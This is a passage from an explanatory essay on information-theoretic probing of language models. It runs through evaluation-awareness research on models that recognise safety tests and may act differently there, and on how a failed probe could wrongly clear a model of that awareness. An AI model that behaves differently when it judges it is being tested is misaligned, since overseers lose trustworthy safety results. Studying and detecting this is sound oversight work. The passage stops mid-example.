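# Information-theoretic probing and what it means for a concept to be absent from a language model

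## Probes, representations and the claim that a concept is absent

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while it processes that text. The network stays frozen while the probe learns. If the probe predicts the property well on texts outside its training set, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the property. They have done this for parts of speech, for the truth of a statement and for whether a prompt comes from a safety test.

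Several quite different situations can leave a probe doing no better than guessing, and people describe all of them by saying "the model does not represent this". Such a failure can suggest that the network lacks the concept altogether, which would often be welcome news in safety work. Telling these situations apart takes some background on what a probe reads, how researchers build one, and how information theory measures the result.

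### What a probe reads

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer computes an update to every token's vector and adds it to what was already there. A recent survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

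h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ for the vectors halfway through the layer, after the attention update. Attention (Attn) moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position's vector separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream and the numbers in it activations. The network's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector, or set of vectors, it computes for that input at that layer.

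A model with 80 layers computes 40,000 such vectors for a prompt of 500 tokens, and a typical probe reads one of them, or an average over positions. The vector is usually taken from the last token of the prompt. In models that generate text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can contain information from the whole prompt.

Whether a probe finds a concept also depends on the layer. *What are They Thinking?*, a 2026 paper, probed Llama-3-8B for four concepts, including ambition, and found accuracies well above 50% at every layer except the embedding layer. At that layer, attention has not yet moved information between tokens, so the last vector depends only on the last token. If every prompt ends in a full stop, that vector is the same for all of them, and no probe could do better than chance.

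### Building and scoring a probe

Probing every layer with a linear classifier goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who studied image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without disturbing what they measure. They wrote that inserting probes amounts to asking whether a part of the model holds any information about some factor. This description conflates whether the information is present with whether a linear classifier can extract it.

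For a current version of the procedure, take the probe that Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built to separate tests from ordinary use. Devbunova took 1,076 questions from standard benchmarks (the tests) and 1,076 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations (the ordinary use), matched for length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed each prompt, and Devbunova saved the last-token activations at ten layers. The next step was to fit a logistic regression at each layer. This multiplies the activation vector h by a vector of learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a probability:

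q(label | h) = σ(w·h + b)

The last step is to score the probe on prompts not used to fit it. Without this step the result would be worthless, because this model's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large a linear classifier can separate about two thousand points under almost any labeling, including a random one.

Some probes use a small neural network instead of a linear classifier, so that they can pick up patterns a single weighted sum would miss. The set of functions a probe can learn is called its probe family, written V.

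Another way to build a probe takes less computation because it skips the regression. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, subtracted the average activation in deployment contexts from the average in test contexts and used the difference as the probe's direction. They did this for all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their preferred probe reached 0.816, against 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. The 0.816 is probably slightly too high, because they picked the best layer on the same dataset.

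Asking a model whether it recognizes a test can be misleading because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a question such as "does this look like a test?" is itself a hint that it is one. A model's answers can also disagree with its activations. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reworded prompts until the models' own answers about being tested fell below chance, while probes on the activations stayed above 0.98 AUROC.

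### How much information, in bits

Accuracy and AUROC rank probes, but they do not measure an amount of information. For that, write T for the label (test or not) and R for the representation. The entropy of the label is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the activations:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If half of all conversations are tests, the entropy of the label is 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one in ten is a test, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and a probe that always answers "not a test" is right 90% of the time without using the model's representations. Chance accuracy therefore depends on the mix of labels, which is why experimenters usually balance them.

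The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation and makes perfect use of it. The difference is the mutual information:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Suppose two labels are equally common, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each example's label. A calibrated predictor is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% probability to its answer each time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. With 90% accuracy, the predictions therefore provide about 0.53 bits, a little over half of the total.

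Researchers can't compute H(T|R) directly because they don't know the true probability of each label given each activation vector. They have only the probe's probabilities q, from which they can compute the cross-entropy H_q(T|R), the average of −log₂ q(correct label) over held-out examples. Cross-entropy is high when a probe is confident in wrong answers. With two possible labels, a probe that is right 90% of the time but assigns 99.9% probability to every answer it gives has a cross-entropy of almost 1 bit, about the same as a probe that always assigns 50% to each label.

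Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, set out how the two quantities relate. The cross-entropy equals the conditional entropy plus a penalty for the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and the penalty is never negative. Hence

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

A good probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, up to sampling error. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that anyone estimating mutual information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the highest lower bound. A bad score doesn't give an upper bound. For example, a probe that has learned nothing and assigns 50% to every answer has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so the inequality becomes I(T;R) ≥ 0, which holds for any two variables.

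### A probe for "this conversation is a test"

Suppose a developer runs safety tests on a model before release. The results are informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the tests, and it might not if it can recognise a test. So the developer trains a linear probe on last-token activations from a middle layer, with balanced labels, to detect whether a conversation is a test. On held-out conversations, the probe is right 50% of the time. The developer wants to write in the safety report that the model does not represent whether it is being tested.

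Real experiments produce such scores. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built test-versus-deployment probes for six open-weight models, using 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in their framing. They scored the probes on a mix of questions from an honesty benchmark and real user messages. Every model exceeded 0.7 AUROC at its best layer. For Nemotron3-49B, though, the best layers were the first ones, at around 0.8, and the last-token probe was near chance in later layers. Someone who probed only the middle of that network would have got the same result as our developer.

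When Heidari and colleagues averaged the probe's score over all the tokens of the prompt, the middle layers of Nemotron3-49B did separate the two kinds of text, but in the wrong direction, with an AUROC of about 0.3. The threshold and orientation had been set on two other benchmarks and came out reversed on this one. The middle layers therefore reflect some difference between the prompts, but it is less clear that this is the difference between a test and a real conversation. The two sets of prompts also differ in topic, style and length, and a signal for "test" should ideally point the same way on every test. Heidari and colleagues leave open why the last token lost the signal, but suggest that the model's later training may have spread it across the prompt.

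Devbunova trained the probe described above to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages. It labelled 0% of a set of conversational test items as tests, but 94.5% of ordinary user requests that had been rewritten as benchmark questions, so it had evidently learned the format. Devbunova then trained the same kind of classifier at the same layer on data in which format no longer predicted the label. This classifier labelled 100% of the conversational items as tests.

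I would not lean too hard on that 100%.

The conversational items were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark and carry no obvious sign of being a test. The second probe had trained on other lines from the same benchmark, so it may have learned to recognise the source. Devbunova explicitly declines to claim that the model lacks the concept.

Other researchers treat the probe's score as a measure of the model itself. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) measured evaluation awareness in each of 15 models as the distance between a probe's best AUROC and 0.5, and reported that it grows with model size. By this measure, a model whose best AUROC is near 0.5 has almost no evaluation awareness. But the peak score of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, dropped substantially when they changed its chat template (the fixed formatting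 around each message), even though its weights stayed the same.

### Five things "absent" can mean

The developer's sentence, "the model does not represent being tested", has at least five readings:

- The information is missing. No reader, however powerful, could do better than guess from these activations, and I(T;R) = 0.
- The information is there but hard to extract, so that getting it out would take a large classifier, a great deal of data or a lot of computation.
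- This probe could not extract it, though another might. The developer may have chosen the wrong layer, token position or training examples.
- The model's own later layers cannot extract it, whatever an outside classifier can do.
- The model does not use it. Changing how the activations encode the concept would leave the model's behaviour as it was.

In the embedding-layer result from Llama-3-8B, information was missing only from the one vector that the probe read. The other positions still held the rest of the prompt. Information is rarely missing from a whole layer, because the activations at all positions together almost always determine the input text.

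Alain and Bengio illustrated how information can be present but hard to extract by printing a picture of a lion next to a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information about the lion as the picture, but a person who had only the dump would not decode it in time to react to the lion.

A linear probe may miss information that the model's later layers can extract, because the probe computes one weighted sum, while those layers form a deep nonlinear network that reads every position. The probe may also find information that the later layers miss, because it was trained on labelled examples of the concept, which the model may never have had. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that the correct answer to a letter-counting question could be decoded from earlier layers even when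 the model went on to give a wrong one.

Researchers have switched between these readings for years. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, collects some examples. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) took a probe's low accuracy to suggest that a network's hidden state did not represent the information. Adi and colleagues (2017) used two of the five readings in one sentence. They wrote that a property no classifier can predict from a sentence's vector is not encoded there, then corrected this in a parenthesis to say that it is not encoded in a useful way, given how the vector is likely to be used.

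Barez and colleagues retain this ambiguity in their 2026 survey of the field, where they write that low accuracy suggests that the information "is absent or the probe is not expressive enough". They also call it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a model does not encode a property. That caution is sensible, but their two explanations omit others, such as unsuitable training data. Devbunova's first probe did not fail because it lacked expressiveness, since the same kind of classifier did far better at the same layer with different training data.

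*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, says more narrowly that a negative result is weak evidence of absence and shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen extraction point. Even that conclusion may be too strong. If Devbunova's second probe detected the concept and not merely the source of the prompts, then the concept was linearly decodable at that point and the first probe missed it.

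## Why the information is almost never missing

On its strongest reading, the developer's sentence means that the information is missing, so I(T;R) = 0. This is almost never true. A network's activations carry at most as much information about a label as the input text does, and they carry exactly as much if different texts always produce different activations. So if the text of a conversation shows that it is a test, the activations do too, even when a probe on them scores 50%.

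### Processing a text cannot add information

The upper limit comes from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. For a label T, a representation R and any function c,

I(T;R) ≥ I(T;c(R))

Because c(R) is computed from R, it cannot contain any information that R lacks, but it can contain less. Suppose R is a year, such as 1987, and T is its century. Dropping the first two digits removes the information about the century, whereas doubling the year preserves it, because halving the result recovers the year.

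A network's forward pass is also a function, applied to the text S, so its activations cannot carry more about T than S does. To show that they don't carry less, Pimentel and colleagues add one premise, which is that every embedding (their term for a token's vector in context) is unique. No two sentences then produce the same vectors, and someone with unlimited computation could undo the network and get the sentence back. They state the result for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and the proof takes three lines:

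I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S))
≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S)))
= I(T;S)

Running BERT on a sentence S cannot add information about T, so I(T;BERT(S)) is at most I(T;S). Undoing BERT recovers S, and that step cannot add information either, so I(T;S) is at most I(T;BERT(S)). Therefore, I(T;BERT(S)) = I(T;S).

The proof holds for any property T, such as a part of speech, the truth of a statement or whether the conversation is a test. A researcher therefore knows before training any probe how the information about T in the activations compares with that in the text, and no probe result can change the answer. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that under this definition it is "nonsensical" to look for syntax in the embeddings of a sentence, and they asked the field to define ease of extraction instead. In practice, their own probes extracted less information from BERT than from plain word embeddings in some languages,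 which could never happen with perfect probes.

### Does every text get its own representation?

Pimentel and colleagues called their premise, that different sentences get different vectors, mild. There are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, and vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution never coincide. This shows that each sentence could have its own vector, but not that a network gives it one, since a network could also send every sentence to the zero vector. Some parts of a transformer do merge different inputs. Layer normalization, for example, rescales each vector to a standard size, so it gives almost the same output for a vector and for its double.

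Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, replaced the assumption with a proof for decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right. They showed that different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token alone, a stronger property than giving different vectors somewhere in the layer. The proof does not cover BERT, the model that Pimentel and colleagues wrote about, because BERT is not a decoder-only transformer.

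The argument starts with two different prompts, s and s′. Write θ for all the network's weights, r(s;θ) for the final-layer vector at the last token, and

D(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

for the squared distance between the two vectors. The prompts collide when D(θ) = 0, so the question is how many settings of the weights make D zero.

D is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and the other operations in a standard transformer are all analytic, and so are combinations of them. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume in the space of weights, just as a curve on a page takes up no area.

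Nikolaou and colleagues then need only one setting of the weights at which the two prompts do not collide, and they construct one by hand. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, they set the weights so that the last vector is the sum of its token and position embeddings. Otherwise, they make one attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ and copy the token there. D is therefore not zero everywhere, so the set of weights at which the two prompts collide has zero volume. Only finitely many prompts fit in the context window, so the set of weights at which any pair collides also has zero volume.

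Developers start training from random weights, usually drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, so the probability of starting in a set with no volume, such as the colliding set, is zero. Each gradient step then replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this map can stretch and bend a region of weights but, outside a negligible set, cannot flatten it into a set with no volume. The probability that the weights land in the colliding set therefore stays zero after any finite number of steps, even when each step uses only a small batch of data.

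The proof requires the network's activation function to be analytic. ReLU, a popular choice in older networks, is not analytic because it has a corner at zero, but all 18 recent models that the paper surveys use analytic functions. Someone could still create collisions deliberately by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding. Any two prompts that differ only in which of those tokens they use would then collide.

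von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, treats each layer separately and finds two possibilities. Either almost all weights give every prompt its own last-token vector at that layer, or no weights do. The embedding layer, where the last vector depends only on the last token, is an example of the second kind.

The result even extends to the model's outputs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that two different prompts almost surely lead to different probabilities for the next token. The complete list of those probabilities would then determine the whole prompt.

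### Looking for collisions

A collision probability of zero does not guarantee any minimum distance between vectors, and two vectors that differ only in the twentieth decimal place would be identical on a real computer. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion in total. With a collision threshold of 0.000001, they found no collisions in any model at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

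They then searched where collisions seemed most likely. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest to each other, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting vectors. Again, they found no collisions. They report over 343 billion pairs per model, but that figure fits only Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, and GPT-2's is about a fifth of that size.

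Prompts that led to the same prediction also had different vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and ended each with an instruction to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was "dog" every time, but in Llama-3.1-8B no two final-layer vectors were less than 6.2 apart. The network could predict the next word without discarding the passage before it.

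These searches cover a tiny part of all possible prompts, so they can't rule out collisions elsewhere. But they make it very unlikely that a collision explains a probe's failure on a few thousand ordinary conversations.

### Reading the prompt back out

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the text from stored activations. It exploits the fact that the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it:

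1. Take the stored vector at the first position. Choose a token from the vocabulary, run the model on it up to the same layer, and compare the resulting vector with the stored one.
2. If the two match within a small tolerance, keep the token. If not, try another.
3. Move to the second position. Run the model on the recovered first token followed by a candidate, and again try candidates until the vector matches.
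4. Continue in this way to the end of the prompt.

No two tokens give the same vector after the same beginning, so only the right token can match. The number of trials is at most the prompt's length times the vocabulary size, or about a million for a twenty-token prompt in GPT-2. SipIt usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on 100 twenty-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random strings of tokens. It recovered every token of every prompt, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour.

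SipIt needs the vectors at all positions. The theorem implies that the last vector would be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for doing this to future work. SipIt also needs the model, because it decodes the activations by running the model on one guess after another. Unlike the developer's linear probe, SipIt outputs the prompt, so someone who wants to know whether the conversation is a test still has to read the prompt and decide.

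A weaker search can fail on the same activations. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also inverted GPT-2, but their method chose a token only at the end of each search. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimization steps. The activations contained the information in both cases. In principle, the attacker could detect a failed search by running the model on the recovered prompt, because a correct prompt reproduced the stored vectors almost perfectly, whereas a wrong token left a large mismatch from that position onwards.

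Linear probes can also miss something as basic as the current token. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear classifiers to identify each token from its own vector. Their accuracy was very high in the earliest layers, fell in the middle, partly recovered, and then declined again near the end. Since the activations determine the text at every layer, the dip must reflect how hard the token is to extract with a linear classifier at that depth.

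### Rounding, long prompts and noise

The theorem treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited decimal places, and Pimentel and colleagues likewise set aside the limits of computer arithmetic in a footnote. On a real computer, rounding can merge two vectors that would otherwise differ. Von Strauss shows how much rounding is safe. If m is the distance between the two closest vectors in a set, then moving each vector by less than m/2 cannot make any of them coincide. Rounding every coordinate to the nearest multiple of δ moves a vector with d coordinates by at most √d·δ/2, so there can be no collisions if

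δ < m/√d

Vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have 4,096 coordinates, so the step has to be smaller than 1/64 of the distance m.

Von Strauss then rounded that model's activations on prompts drawn from film reviews and web text. No prompts collided in the 16-bit format in which he ran the model, or when he rounded each number to 8 bits. At 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values per number, 1,713 pairs collided, mainly in the deeper layers. His rounding method was crude because it used one scale per layer, set by the largest number in that layer. A better method might have kept more pairs apart.

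Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights. That produces a slightly different network, whose activations can still take many values. Von Strauss rounded the activations themselves, which could make two prompts' activations identical. If a probe fails on activations stored in a compressed format, it therefore makes sense to check whether the format lost the information before concluding that the model did.

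Von Strauss also points out that the guarantee about training may fail when developers clip gradients or train in low precision, and both are common. For real models, the collision searches are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem.

When prompts are very long, some different prompts must share the same vector at the last token. One vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible vectors. This hardly affects ordinary conversations, because most of those prompts are gibberish and natural text is far more predictable. It also doesn't affect the whole layer, which gains 65,536 bits with every token.

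*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a similar counting argument to show that, at finite precision, prompts of a given length can produce only a limited number of different outputs. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) shows that a vector with d coordinates cannot preserve every pattern of attention over more than d + 1 tokens. That result covers the whole continuum of attention weights a layer could in principle assign, but the injectivity theorem requires the network to separate only the patterns that actual prompts produce.

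Some quite short prompts also come close to colliding. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved that repeating a sequence's last token changes the last-token vector less and less as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. This happens because attention takes a weighted average, and one more copy of a token barely changes an average over many. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors for a row of ones and the same row with an extra one came close to the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama and Mistral fit this pattern, since most were pieces of code that differed only in the number of line breaks at the end.

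*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) derives a related bound. If two inputs end in the same token and follow the same long prompt, their final vectors differ by at most a constant divided by the prompt's length. A long system prompt could therefore make the last token a poor place to look for small differences in what the user wrote.

Measurements on ordinary text are more reassuring. In GPT-2, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the distance between the closest prompts grew with length at first and then levelled off. Von Strauss found that it stayed fairly stable, relative to the size of the vectors, between 16 and 512 tokens in Llama and Qwen models. He also divided the distance between two prompts by the number of tokens in which they differ, and this ratio fell with length. Part of the fall is probably due to the division itself, because he compared random pairs of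 texts, which differ at almost every position, so longer prompts meant a larger divisor.

Noise can destroy information in the same way as rounding. SipIt is guaranteed to work only if the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the closest candidate vectors. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tried to protect prompts by adding Gaussian noise to one vector from the middle of the network. An attacker who knew the type of noise then tried to pick out the right prompt from a large set. None of the 1,536 noise settings both kept the model's predictions moderately accurate and hid the prompt moderately well. One type of noise reduced the share of GPT-2 prompts an inverter could recover from 94% with clean activations to 0%, but it also damaged the model's predictions. A normal forward pass adds no such noise, so a developer who saves activations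 at the usual precision keeps nearly all the information.

### What can really be missing

Nikolaou and colleagues write that when probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". This is true of anything the prompt determines, but some labels depend on something else.

Later text is one example. A vector at position 10 depends only on the first ten tokens, so a probe there has no access to what the user writes at position 50. It might predict some of that text, because the start of a conversation is often a clue to the rest, but by the data-processing inequality it can't do better than an ideal predictor given those ten tokens. If the developer's probe reads the end of the system prompt and only the user's message gives away the test, the probe's failure is no evidence about the rest of the network.

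Other labels are not in the text. Suppose the developer builds the tests by replaying real conversations word for word. The same text is then sometimes a test and sometimes not, and the network computes the same activations each time. If tests and real conversations are equally common and contain the same mix of texts, I(T;S) = 0, and every probe on every layer will be right half the time. The developer's sentence would then be true in its strongest sense, but only because of how the developer built the tests, and it would also be true of any other model.

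Mixed cases are probably more common. Suppose half of the tests are replays and the other half contain a phrase that real users never write. An ideal reader recognizes every test in the second half. Among the remaining conversations, one in three is a test, and the reader can do no better than guess that each one is real. The text then provides 0.31 of the 1 bit needed to separate tests from real conversations, and no probe can be right more than 75% of the time on average.

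Facts stored in the weights need a different calculation. Suppose someone picks a door code at random and asks a model for it. The question is the same whatever the code is, so the text carries no information about it. If the code appeared in the training data, the weights may have stored it, and the model may write it into its activations while reading the question. If it did not, and nothing else in the training data hints at it, the information is missing. With θ again standing for the weights, the general limit is

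I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S,θ)

A lossless network preserves the contribution of S, but its weights may contain no knowledge, and a fact they do contain may not show up in the activations for a particular prompt.

*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) shows how easily the two get mixed up. The paper converts a language model to a version called Cloe, whose weights can take only three values, and examines what the conversion destroyed. A linear probe on the original model's final layer correctly answered 43.76% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. On Cloe, it scored 26.19%, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper concludes that the specialist information is "substantially absent" from Cloe's representation.

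Under the definition used here, that conclusion doesn't follow. Each exam question has a fixed correct answer, so the text of the question determines the answer. If Cloe still gives every question its own activations, those activations also determine the answer, and an unlimited reader could look it up. The injectivity theorem doesn't cover weights restricted to three values, but in the paper's own measurements Cloe's representations spread over about as many directions as the original's, so there is no sign that they collapsed. Cloe more likely lost knowledge in the weights that had let the original model turn a question into something closer to its answer. That loss matters for safety, but mutual information between answers and activations doesn't measure it.

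### The prompt already contains the model's future behaviour

The same reasoning applies to what a model will do next. Suppose it always picks the most likely next token, so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. With the weights fixed, any feature B of the reply, such as whether it contains a lie, is then a function of the prompt S. Nothing about B remains uncertain to someone who knows S and can compute without limit, so

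I(B;S) = H(B)

A reader with unlimited computing power can extract B from the prompt by running the model. If the model picks its tokens at random, the reader can't predict the random draws from the prompt, but can still work out everything else about the reply.

Suppose the developer now asks whether an early layer represents that the model is about to lie. If the layer is lossless, the answer as measured by mutual information is yes, and we can know this without examining the network. The answer is also yes for the token embeddings, before the first layer has computed anything, for the activations of a second, untrained network with random weights, and for a text file containing the prompt.

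## Usable information: what a limited reader can extract

A reader with unlimited computation who already has the prompt gains nothing from a network's activations, but real readers can gain a great deal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) therefore builds the reader's limits into the definition of information. Like mutual information, its measure is the reader's uncertainty before seeing the representation minus the uncertainty after, but the reader has to pick a predictor from a fixed set.

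### From mutual information to V-information

Xu and colleagues call this set a predictive family. For a probing experiment it is the probe family V, for example all logistic regressions. Each member f takes a representation r and returns a probability for every possible label t, written f[r](t). It also returns probabilities when it receives no representation at all, which they write as ∅. The uncertainties before and after are

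H_V(T) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](T)]

H_V(T|R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](T)]

where the infimum (inf) runs over all f in V. It is the lowest average loss that members of the family reach or can get arbitrarily close to. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

The definition puts one condition on V, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a member of V gives certain probabilities for some representation, V must also contain a member that gives those same probabilities for every input. The reader can then always ignore the representation. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, describes this as setting weights to zero, which any logistic regression can do. The condition ensures that seeing the representation never makes the reader's best prediction worse, so usable information is never negative. It also ensures that usable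 information is zero whenever the label and representation are independent.

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it equals the variance the regression explains, up to a constant factor. Most probes fall between these extremes.

The arrow in I_V(R→T) shows that usable information depends on direction, whereas mutual information is the same in both directions. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but no known fast method recovers them from the product. A reader with limited time can therefore extract information about the product from the primes, but almost none about the primes from the product.

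### Why computation can create usable information

Suppose someone intercepts a collection of encrypted messages and wants to predict a label T for each, such as its topic. With public-key encryption such as RSA, an unlimited reader who knows the public key can work out the plain text, so the encrypted text R has as much mutual information with the topic as the plain text does. Now let V be a set of ordinary text classifiers and let c be the decryption algorithm. Xu and colleagues point out that

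I_V(c(R)→T) > I_V(R→T) ≈ 0

Decryption has increased the usable information, which the data-processing inequality seems to forbid.

The data processing inequality holds for unlimited readers because they can include any processing step c in their own predictor. If f predicts the topic from plain text, then "decrypt, then apply f" predicts it from encrypted text, and the family of all functions contains both. A text classifier cannot decrypt RSA, so the combined predictor lies outside V, the family of predictors available to the reader, and decrypting the text first adds usable information. In general, c can add usable information only when V contains some predictor f but not "apply c, then f".

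Hewitt illustrates the same point with three boxes that each receive hard logic puzzles. The first prints the solution, the second prints it in a code made of two nonsense words, and the third prints a serial number unique to the puzzle. A reader with unlimited computing power can get the solution from any of them, since the serial number identifies the puzzle and the reader can solve it. A reader with little computing power can use the solution directly and can learn the two-word code from a few solved examples, but can't get the solution from the serial number. An untrained network that gives every prompt its own vector is a bit like the third box, although its vectors usually keep some of the prompt's surface features.

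Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial videos of moving digits. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so mutual information could not show which frames were neighbours. For a neural network that predicted one frame from another, nearby frames were more informative than distant ones, and that difference was enough to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

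A layer can therefore make "this conversation is a test" easier for the developer to extract, even though it adds no information beyond what is in the prompt. For example, a linear probe may fail on the token embeddings but succeed at layer 20.

### Two bits and their XOR

A representation can fully determine a label even when a linear reader can extract no information about it. Let A and B be two independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let the label T be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. If the representation is R = (A, B), the mutual information between R and T is 1 bit, because the two flips together determine the label.

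A logistic probe computes a score s = w₁A + w₂B + b and turns it into a probability. The average score is b + (w₁ + w₂)/2 both when the flips agree (R is (0,0) or (1,1)) and when they differ (R is (0,1) or (1,0)). Cross-entropy is a convex function of the score, so giving every example this average score instead would not raise the average loss. The probe therefore does no better than a constant prediction. The best constant prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of 1 bit per example, so H_V(T|R) = H_V(T) = 1 and the usable information is zero.

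Now give the probe a third feature, the product AB. The label can be written as

T = A + B − 2AB

which is linear in the three features. A probe with the score k(A + B − 2AB − ½) is right every time, and its loss approaches zero as k grows. The usable information is now 1 bit. One multiplication created all of it, and a single nonlinear layer of a network can do that multiplication.

A linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy even when the usable information is zero bits. One that answers "differ" whenever at least one flip is 1 gets three of the four cases right. It is wrong only on (1,1), but its score is highest there, and the loss on that case outweighs the gains on the others. Training on cross-entropy would therefore push the weights back to zero.

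### When the averages coincide

The XOR calculation used only the fact that both labels have the same average representation. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor beats the best constant prediction, under any convex loss, if and only if every label has the same average representation.

The convexity argument above proves one direction of the equivalence. For the other, if the means differ, we can start from the best constant prediction and lower the cross-entropy by moving the weights slightly along the difference between the means, so the constant is not the best linear predictor. For logistic probes, I_V(R→T) = 0 therefore means that the average activation vector is the same for tests as for real conversations, so the difference between the two averages is zero and gives no direction for a probe.

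The theorem also shows how to make a concept linearly absent. The paper's method, LEACE, makes the class means coincide while provably changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes a single direction. After Belrose and colleagues applied it to BERT's vectors for short biographies, logistic regression could recover a person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

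Researchers call such a representation linearly guarded. Even if the developer's network had this property for "test", quite a lot of information about the concept could still leak, first of all on data the eraser has never seen. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe trained on the same data as the eraser scores an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so the score shows only that the erasure was computed correctly. On new conversations, the two averages will differ at least a little.

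He and colleagues also note that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the class means are equal. For example, activations might have a single coordinate, with all real conversations at 0, 90% of tests at 1 and the other 10% at −9. Both averages are 0, so a logistic probe can extract nothing. But a threshold at ½ classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly, and the coordinate's AUROC is 0.9. A probe that minimizes cross-entropy will not find this threshold, because a linear score that rises from 0 to 1 falls nine times as far from 0 to −9. Someone who wants to rule out linear detection should probably also try classifiers trained on other objectives.

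Groups within the data can hide a concept too. Suppose three quarters of the developer's tests are about coding, against one quarter of the real conversations, and the activations again have one coordinate:

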